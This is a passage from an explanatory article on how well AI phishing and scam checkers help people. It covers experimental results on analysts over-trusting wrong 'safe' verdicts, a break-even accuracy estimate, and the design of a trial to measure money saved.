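| Not malicious, wrongly | 46% | 17% |

A wrong "not malicious" verdict from the AI raised the share of analysts who missed the phishing email from 17% to 46%. Correct "not malicious" verdicts reduced false alarms. The differences for "malicious" verdicts were small enough to be due to chance. Analysts apparently checked the AI's warnings for themselves but tended to accept its reassurances.

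These figures also suggest roughly how accurate a checker must be to help people catch phishing. If the AI wrongly clears a share *m* of phishing emails, analysts who see its verdicts miss 12% × (1 − *m*) + 46% × *m* of all phishing emails, while the control group misses about 18%. The two rates are equal when *m* is about 17%, so analysts would miss more phishing with an AI that wrongly clears more than one phishing email in six than with no AI. This break-even point is uncertain because it depends on the difference between 88% and 82%, which wasn't statistically significant.

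Bono had told the analysts that about 5% of the AI's "not malicious" verdicts were wrong, and part of the analysts' pay depended on accuracy. Norton's users have less training and aren't given an error rate, so they may trust a wrong "safe" verdict even more than the analysts did if they ignore any precautions on the card.

Knowing a scam checker's error rate might help people use it. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (2026) reviews earlier research, including a 2021 experiment in which 438 students judged ten emails with warnings based on other people's reports. The warnings' accuracy rate mattered more than the number of reports or who had made them. A higher rate led students to catch more phishing, raise fewer false alarms and follow the warnings more often. In another 2021 experiment, 865 participants relied more on a website checker when their trust matched its real accuracy, and those who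 relied on it more were better at avoiding phishing sites.

### Nobody has measured the money saved

None of these experiments tested Norton's tool or measured money saved. They gave participants messages to judge, so participants didn't have to become suspicious on their own. At best, the experiments estimate how well people use advice once they have it, but not how many victims would have asked for it.

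A direct test would offer the tool to a randomly chosen half of a large group and compare the two halves' losses after a year. In a Global Anti-Scam Alliance survey that Fox News cites, 23% of respondents across 42 countries had lost money to a scam in the past year. If the trial had a similar rate and the tool cut the number of victims by a tenth, researchers would need about 5,000 people in each half for an 80% chance of detecting the effect. Detecting a difference in the amount of money lost would take far more people, because a few losses of several hundred thousand dollars in one half could hide the tool's savings.
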